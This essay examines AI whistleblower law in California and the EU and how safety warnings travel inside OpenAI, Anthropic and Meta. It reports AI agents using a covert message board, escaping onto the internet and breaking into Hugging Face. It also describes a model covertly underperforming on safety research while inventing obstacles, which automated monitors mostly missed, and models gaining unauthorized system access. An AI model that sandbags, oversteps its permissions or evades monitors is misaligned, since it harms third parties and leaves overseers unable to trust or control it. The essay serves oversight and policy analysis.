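Suppose a tester at an AI company in San Francisco finds that a new model gives expert help with making a biological weapon once someone gets around its weak safeguards. Her managers read her report and decide to release the model anyway. She wants to warn the government without losing her job.

Before 2026, she would have had to rely mainly on Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report a violation of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority over them. But releasing a dangerous model didn't necessarily violate any law. Court-made rules against dismissals that harm the public might have helped her, although it is hard to predict how a judge would apply them. She could also have faced a lawsuit over trade secrets, because federal immunity covers confidential disclosures to officials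 or a lawyer only when they concern a suspected violation of the law.

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, partly closes this gap. It protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Her case should qualify, because the law's list of dangers includes expert help with biological weapons.

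An employee could report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or her manager. If the company then fired her, she would have to show that her report had probably contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This burden matters because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone, and the employee rarely has access to the messages that would prove the real reason.

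Small changes to her story would leave her without this protection. If the model gave excellent help with conventional explosives, the danger would not count as catastrophic, however many people might die, because the law covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, certain crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. SB 53 also wouldn't protect her if she were a contractor, even though AI companies often use contractors for safety testing.

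Her job also matters, because the rule on catastrophic risks covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A tester probably qualifies, but an engineer on another team who happened to read her report might not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says a court may have to decide how far the definition extends. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

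She may have a second way to report the danger. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Because breaking these rules is illegal, Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. If the company announced that the model had passed its biological tests, a colleague in marketing who knew otherwise could tell the attorney general. The law therefore now treats some false assurances about safety much more like false financial accounts, though a company can still avoid liability by keeping its statements vague.

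SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let covered employees report these dangers anonymously and to give them monthly updates on any investigation. At least once a quarter, developers must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report (full text at FindLaw). An executive therefore can't lawfully keep such a report from the board indefinitely, whereas OpenAI's own policy lets the compliance team decide whether directors hear about a concern.

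A quarterly briefing could still come too late. If the tester files her report in the first week of a quarter, the directors may not see it for almost three months, by which time customers have been using the model for weeks. She may also lose her anonymity, because SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company to look for the person behind a report, and only a few people may have seen the results she describes.

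The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of state whistleblower protections. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in that much revenue about every eight seconds. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat, because she can seek damages and ask a judge to block the retaliation while the case continues.

### If the tester worked in Dublin, or Congress passed a law

In Europe, the tester could report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models. The office launched an online reporting tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

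The EU's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since then, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the act. Previously, they had to rely mainly on confidentiality, according to the European law journal eucrim. The office aims to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It then has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to describe what it has done.

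The tester would still have to report a breach of the law, not just a danger. This is easier in Europe, because the AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. If her employer ignored her test results, she could argue that it had failed to do so.

She might also be able to go public. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, EU law may protect disclosures to the media or civil society groups if an earlier report didn't lead to appropriate action in time, or if the person reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. A tester in San Francisco can also send a report to the AI Office, but it is much less certain that European law would protect her job.

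A federal law could protect the tester who found that a model helped with conventional explosives, wherever in the United States she worked. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths, so she would have a good case. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended them to contractors.

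The bill had not become law by late August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment its best chance of reaching a vote. In September, efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Information reports that AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that trade secrets could leak.

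If the tester took her results to an independent safety group, neither California law would clearly protect her. OpenAI's policy protects reports to outside authorities, which it defines as government bodies. The "Right to Warn" letter asked companies for a channel to an independent organization as well as regulators. Such a group might understand the results better than a state lawyer, but it has no power to demand documents and may be less able to keep them secure.

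### Whether employees use the new channels

There is very little public evidence that employees use internal reporting channels. OpenAI (2026) says it has had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, since April 2024. *Call on AI Companies* found that in mid-2025 none of the major AI companies published figures on how many reports they received or what happened to them. SB 53 requires large developers to show reports to their directors, but not to publish how many they receive. A low number of reports would not be reassuring, because many of the AI employees who answered AIWI's first survey did not know that their company had a reporting policy.

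Some employees do warn their superiors. In a letter to Altman in October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They gave this warning months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin's account of the letter, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered their earlier questions in August.

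If the report is accurate, employees clearly warned the executives, who chose speed anyway. The public account doesn't show whether the board's safety committee heard about the warnings. SB 53's quarterly briefing covers only reports made through the anonymous process, not conversations with executives. Directors may therefore be less likely to learn of a problem when an employee raises it openly with the boss, as most companies encourage, than when the employee reports it anonymously.

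## Company safety statements compared with practice

When an AI company breaks a public promise about safety, someone may have lied, plans may have changed, or the people who made the promise may not have known what their staff were doing. To tell which, outsiders need to know who inside the company noticed that its practice didn't match the promise, and when. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each left enough of a record to attempt this.

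### Promises and launches from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ten months later, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. That month, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that executives had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

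Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Leike's complaint that OpenAI had let safety "take a back seat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups.

OpenAI's promise to the team was smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. If a company has 100 units when it makes such a promise and 1,000 four years later, the team's 20 units are only 2% of the later total. OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of the computing power near the end of the four years, in 2027. But that wouldn't explain why it dissolved the team after ten months, and it has never published figures that would show whether it was keeping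 the promise.

If Kahn's sources are right, upward reporting worked in this case. The team told executives what it needed, and the executives refused. The facts didn't reach outsiders, including researchers who may have joined OpenAI because they believed a fifth of its computing power was going to safety.

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers before releasing them. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the model's May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One employee told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* treats the report as one of a growing list of such claims. OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged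 that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

OpenAI ran the tests, so it technically kept its promise, but both the testers and the executives who set the date knew how little time there was. Fixing the date first is a problem because testers then have to prove that a model isn't ready, much as Thiokol's engineers had to the night before Challenger's launch. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had no time to double-check their work, and that an analysis after the release found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In its safety report that August, OpenAI rated persuasion as a borderline medium risk, which its rules allowed. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he quit in 2026, has also criticized its launches.

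Meta's case concerns performance more than safety, but it shows how a company can publish a misleading number. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. Meta disclosed in the small print that it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. Customers could not download that version, and the one they could download later placed 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

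Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, said a separate rumor that the company had trained its models on test questions was "simply not true". But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had just left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. He said Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

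LeCun ran a separate research group and did not lead the work on Llama 4, so some of what he said may be secondhand. If LeCun is right, people below Zuckerberg produced the misleading number, and he found out too late. That looks more like Nokia, where middle managers oversold their progress to their bosses, than a company whose staff copied a dishonest leader. Zuckerberg's anger could have made the remaining staff more careful with numbers or more guarded about what they told him.

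### How Anthropic changed its promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's central promise was to pause training or delay a release whenever the company's models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. The policy also allowed Anthropic's board to change it.

Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy several times. It rewrote the policy in October 2024. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed a security requirement to exclude the most sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause AI development unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it made little sense to keep such a commitment "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new version, Anthropic would delay its work if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe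 was significant.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording of goals that the company has met or substantially changed. For example, Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 to become as good as hundreds of paid outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In February it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and in October it recorded the goal as complete.

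The policy kept changing after February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the company redacts and reviews its risk reports.

Anthropic's defenders can argue that a company deceives nobody when it changes a promise in public and explains why. That is mostly right if the change comes before the company acts against the old rule. A company that could never revise a foolish rule might be tempted to break it quietly, which would be worse. Kaplan also explained the February revision to a national magazine, so it was hard to miss.

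One weakness of this argument is that people had already relied on the old promise. Someone who turned down another job in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to stop if necessary could not undo that choice in 2026. Whether Anthropic misled that person depends on what its leaders expected when they made the promise. If they already doubted that they would stop while their rivals continued, they should have said so then. If they changed their minds later, they were honest but perhaps too optimistic, like many of the executives whose first misstatements Schrand and Zechman traced to overconfidence.

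Being open about changes also doesn't stop a standard from slipping. NASA documented its waivers for the shuttle's seals, and its standard eroded anyway. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model with a danger score above 50, raises the limit to 70 in May, and in June releases a model that scores 60. Nobody has lied, and the model complies with the current rule. Readers will see that the standard has moved only if they can still find the original limit. Anthropic's archive of old goals is useful because it provides part of the dated history of limits that an outsider would need to spot normalization of deviance.

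The new policy still allows delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would hold back its next model while it strengthened protections against unauthorized hacking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he might extend the delay in January. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei had defended the company's record by pointing out that it had held back another model, Mythos, for four months.

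These delays are better evidence than promises, because waiting normally costs money. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on news of the latest delay. A tester at Anthropic who owned stock would not have lost money that day by raising the alarm. It is harder to know what the company would do if investors objected to a delay that drove customers away.

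### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outsiders can judge a company's risk report only by what it contains, unless an independent reviewer sees more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their dangers, had that role for Anthropic's August report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct for Anthropic's models as of July 2026.

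METR agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

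Anthropic was more candid with its reviewer than with the public. It may have had a good reason, since a detailed account of gaps in monitoring could help an attacker, or even a model that had learned to avoid being caught. But the omissions made the company look better than the full evidence did, and a company with legitimate reasons for secrecy should apply them equally to favorable and unfavorable evidence. METR partly corrected this by telling readers whether the missing examples were favorable to the company, without describing them.

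Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback led them to clarify some wording and improve part of their methodology, but not to change any conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could see evidence the company had withheld from the public, but not evidence missing from that version.

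Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses that the August report disclosed publicly. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic exposed a good deal of its models' written reasoning to grading during training. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out the parts that would worry a reader. A company that wanted only to reassure people would probably have omitted both lapses from the report.

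METR has also disagreed with Anthropic on specific points. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claims about AI automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR had much greater access for a third review, in November, including to extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by July 15.

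The terms for the November review were also better. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing material mattered. In September, Amodei had promised to go further and give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accounting firm with similar ties to a client might have to turn down the audit. The objection is fair, but METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is some evidence that it doesn't just approve what it receives.

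### How OpenAI found out about its own attack

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the basic sequence of missed signals is public. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the server crash in early July didn't know about the agents' improvised message board, which an internal team had seen in late May. The table combines OpenAI's dates with those in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

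| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet | One internal team saw instances of both |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to the board and let the test continue |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI responded to the server crash | The leaders in charge didn't know about the board |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reached its peak | Nobody realized it was happening |
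| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data | Staff thought of the company as a possible victim |
| July 19 | An alert went off in OpenAI's own systems | Security staff started to investigate |
| July 20 | Investigators connected the alert to Hugging Face | OpenAI knew it was responsible |

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI's connection to the Hugging Face break-in became clear when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that they had already been canceled. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on July 21. By then, Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said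 he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

By Tom's Hardware's count, OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face about the attack. The delay is a fair measure of how badly OpenAI was watching its models, but not of its honesty, because it didn't work out what had happened until about a day before it went public. The more important question is why the people who had seen the message board in May didn't tell the people who could have acted on it.

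When WIRED asked OpenAI that question, a spokesperson repeated that the company could have responded earlier "with the benefit of hindsight". Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had already written on X that his team was unaware of the agents' covert messages in early July and was pursuing a very different theory. OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, but it has not published an explanation of whether the team in May failed to see the danger, told the wrong person, or thought nobody would be interested.

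The outside investigators couldn't answer this either. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine the period from July 7 to July 13. They received about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and reasoned, a level of access that METR called "an excellent precedent". The investigators could say a great deal about how the agents passed messages to each other but very little about how the staff did, because the failures of upward reporting in May and June fell outside the period they examined.

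OpenAI also released information in stages. On July 23, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack because the investigation was ongoing, and the next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). In August it revealed new details in a conference talk, not a written report (Fortune, 2026). The 37-page report came out on August 26, five weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility. Five weeks is not unreasonable for a complicated investigation, though WIRED found that the report still left basic questions about the timeline unanswered.

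In July, Fortune (2026) asked whether the models that carried out the attack had reached the "critical" level of danger in OpenAI's rules. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that, on a plain reading of the rules, they had. OpenAI didn't answer directly and said it was conducting a review. A month later, the company wrote that its upcoming Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities", but this didn't establish how it had classified the models in the attack.

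### What members of Congress asked

A group of 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 23 questions on August 10 and requested answers within two weeks. They asked when and how OpenAI first learned of the attack, whether it had been monitoring the models, and how many times in the past year one of its models had acted outside its permitted limits. They also asked how many of those cases the company had disclosed to a government body, to anyone affected, or to the public.

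The lawmakers asked two questions about upward reporting. They asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. They also asked which rules determined when staff had to tell the leadership about an incident, and whether staff had followed them.

According to the October letter from House Democrats, OpenAI's answer didn't mention the two employees who had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring. If the letter and the report of the warnings are both right, this omission is a more serious lapse in candor than the slow detection, because Congress had asked for this information. The omission could still be innocent if whoever wrote the answer had never heard about the warnings. In that case, the executives who were warned hadn't passed the warnings on, even after the attack that the warnings might have prevented.

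The two sets of warnings failed in different ways. Word of the May sighting of the message board apparently never reached the leaders responsible for security. The complaint about monitoring reached executives, who reportedly chose speed. Better rules about whom to tell might have brought the first warning to the security leaders, but would not have changed the executives' decision.

The lawmakers also wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI had released a model it rated as high risk for cyberattacks without certain safeguards that its Preparedness Framework called for. By their account, OpenAI's reason was that the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. But OpenAI had acknowledged that month that it had no robust tests for that ability. If this is accurate, OpenAI relied on a judgment it could not robustly test, though it did so openly.

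Attorneys general from 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the attack, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. The public reports lack dated messages between the staff who saw the problem and the people they told, and a subpoena could produce them.

### Warnings that did reach the top

After the attack, OpenAI made several decisions that suggest its leaders still hear bad news. In August it paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards) on the latest models it planned to release. It also moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its report. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that Anthropic also reported slowing reinforcement learning after its own incidents.

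OpenAI also wrote a stricter rule for alerts. When a severe alert about a model goes off, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, before the rule existed, on-call staff looked at an alert and let the test continue.

A second pause soon followed. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Someone evidently noticed that problem and told people who could stop the work, which hadn't happened in May.

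These pauses came when OpenAI was under investigation and another escape would have been a disaster for it. They are good evidence that its leaders listened to warnings in the fall of 2026, but weaker evidence about what they would have done a year earlier, when fewer people were watching. NASA also became much more careful after Challenger, but the Columbia board found in 2003 that the old habits had returned.

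The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved it. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. The unwelcome test results reached the people who decide about releases, and they gave up a major product because of them. The case against OpenAI's upward reporting would be much stronger if executives had released the model and the results had come out later.

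The fourth step in the claim about candor, that leaders decide about safety without the facts, did not hold for one of the company's most important decisions of the year. This one decision doesn't show how many weaker warnings never reached leaders, since a strange message in a server log is much easier to overlook than a model that fails its main tests.

In November, OpenAI published an embarrassing finding about a related model, GPT-6 Astra. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reports that the model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Employees had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, so researchers gave it matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was research on making models more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. An earlier model,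 GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI linked the drop to ethical doubts in the model's reasoning about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and said that openly refusing would arguably have been right in many such cases. Its automated monitors mostly missed the behavior, and it did not find the exact cause. The company learned of the problem because people noticed something odd and investigated, and it then told the public, as a candid company should.

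The finding also means that a board can be misinformed even when every employee reports honestly. If researchers use a model to develop or test a safeguard and the model quietly does a poor job, the directors will hear that the best available method failed. A whistleblowing policy doesn't help with that, because no person is withholding information.

### What outside auditors could learn by 2027

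The White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with President Donald Trump on September 29. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies will choose their auditors a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

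According to Cotra, a deeper problem is that AI companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could check. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and good scores on published tests may mean only that the company trained the model to do well on them. An auditor who disagrees with a developer has no equivalent of the accounting rules that settled the dispute at WorldCom.

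Internal reporting is easier to audit than the danger of a model. An auditor can use dates and documents to check whether a test result reached a director before a launch, without needing a science of AI risk. In OpenAI's case, an internal team saw the message board around May 26, and the leaders responsible for security still didn't know about it on July 6, a delay of at least 41 days. An auditor could calculate this delay for every serious warning in a company's files and compare it with how long good news took to reach leaders at the same level.

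The auditor wouldn't need to read everything. If 10% of serious written warnings never reach anyone who can act on them, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one that got lost. If only 2% get lost, the chance falls to about 45%, so finding none would be much less reassuring. The auditor has to draw the sample at random, because a company that picks the files could leave out the worst ones without altering any documents.

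Preparing to share records with an outsider can uncover problems a company missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found a fourth case, from January, in a set the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company says it has notified everyone affected. The January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, though nobody seems to have hidden it.

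Files contain only the warnings that someone wrote down. To find the others, an auditor would have to interview testers without their managers present and talk to people who have left. The auditor could ask each of them to describe the last result that worried them and say whom they told, then check whether that person remembers it. Employees may not speak freely to someone their employer is paying, but they would have more reason to if the company promised in writing not to ask the auditor for names.

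AI companies have already given outsiders some access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in early 2026 of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR could tell readers whether the companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions. An auditor under the accord should have at least that right. It should also be able to choose which months to examine, which METR and Redwood couldn't do when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

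The auditors' findings also have to reach the directors. At WorldCom, the head of internal audit got results by going to a board member while the finance chief was asking her to wait. If the new auditors report only to the executives who hired them, they would have to take a finding that executives had ignored a warning first to the people with the most reason to dismiss it.

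## Resignations and dismissals of safety staff, 2024 to 2026

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with an organization can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). When leaving is easy, those who care most about quality tend to go first, so the organization loses the people most likely to complain. But managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it could credibly leave. Loyalty makes people stay and complain for longer before they go.

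Outsiders can see that an engineer has resigned, but it is hard for them to tell whether the reason was a dangerous model or something unrelated to safety. Objections from staff are more informative, but staff mostly raise them in meetings that outsiders don't attend. Some people resign so that they can speak publicly. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AI as capable as people, left in October 2024 to work with fewer constraints. Fortune (2024) reports his complaint that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish. He also said that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. Leaving made him easier for the public to believe, but OpenAI lost a critic who could argue with its managers in person.

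Counting departures doesn't reveal much. If a company has 200 safety staff and loses 10% of them a year, 20 will leave each year without any scandal. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Companies with thousands of employees will have some weeks with several senior departures by chance.

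Gizmodo lists four people with senior safety jobs who left OpenAI between May 2024 and the summer of 2026. Even if all four had innocent reasons, each departure left staff with one fewer person they knew and could warn.

### Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, announced his departure by posting "I resigned" on X. He gave no reason for about three days, then posted the complaints about computing power and "shiny products" and said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. He had therefore raised his objections before leaving, and outsiders learned much more from his explanation than from the resignation alone. He criticized the company's priorities but did not accuse it of lying.

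In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Greg Brockman replied for himself and Altman, thanking Leike and saying OpenAI had helped pioneer the science of testing AI for catastrophic risks. Brockman and Leike could both have been right, because a company can do pioneering research and still give the researchers too little computing power.

Lawfare argued that the resignations made it harder to see the board's earlier fight with Altman as ordinary corporate politics. It reasoned that researchers who worried about AI risk had good reason to work at OpenAI, so something serious must have driven them out. This is a fair argument, but Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he could continue his work even though he gave up his influence at OpenAI.

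Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the month before, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on AI's risks, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. If he was right, employees could still tell their managers about a danger but had more trouble telling anyone else.

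### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X that received more than 115 million views. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He said that both were racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that he was leaving the industry.

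The next day he was more measured in an interview for Mills' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought people in the industry were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI or China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

These statements are compatible, because someone can think that a company follows all its safety procedures but still shouldn't be building the product. Coxon's resignation is therefore poor evidence that candor had eroded at Anthropic. He had also been there for only four months, which is a short time in which to observe a decline.

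Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he could not profit from raising the share price by exaggerating the power of its models. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized OpenAI just as harshly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

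Hubinger agreed in public with a colleague who had just denounced Anthropic, which people who fear retaliation from their employer don't usually do. The reply is good evidence that Anthropic's staff could speak frankly about the overall danger. The public also learned from it that Anthropic had no plan for the hardest part of its work, which someone deciding how strictly to regulate the company would want to know.

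But this kind of candor may be easy for Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more responsible company. Skeptics suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. A general warning also does little to help a director decide whether to release a particular model. For that, the director needs to hear about recent failed tests, which are more embarrassing to admit and harder to turn into publicity.

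Estimates of the chance of extinction are also nearly impossible to check. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who later became chief scientist of the UK's AI safety institute, put it at around 50%, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Hubinger and Irving can both be candid about what they believe and still give unreliable numbers.

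A company can also tolerate dissent without acting on it. Hirschman described this among American officials during the Vietnam War, drawing on an account by James Thomson, a former White House staff member. Officials who doubted the war stayed in their jobs, and their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters. Everyone knew what they would say, so it was easy to listen politely and carry on. This allowed the dissenters to feel they had done their duty and their colleagues to feel they had considered both sides.

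The best test of whether Anthropic's dissent is of this kind is whether the company's decisions change. By September 12, four days after Coxon's post, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators more access. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to improve security. The Hugging Face attack had already put both companies under pressure, so it is hard to say how much Coxon or Hubinger contributed to these changes. To credit them, an outsider would need evidence from inside Anthropic, such as a draft plan that managers changed after a named employee objected.

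### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson quit OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major launches. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic and told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

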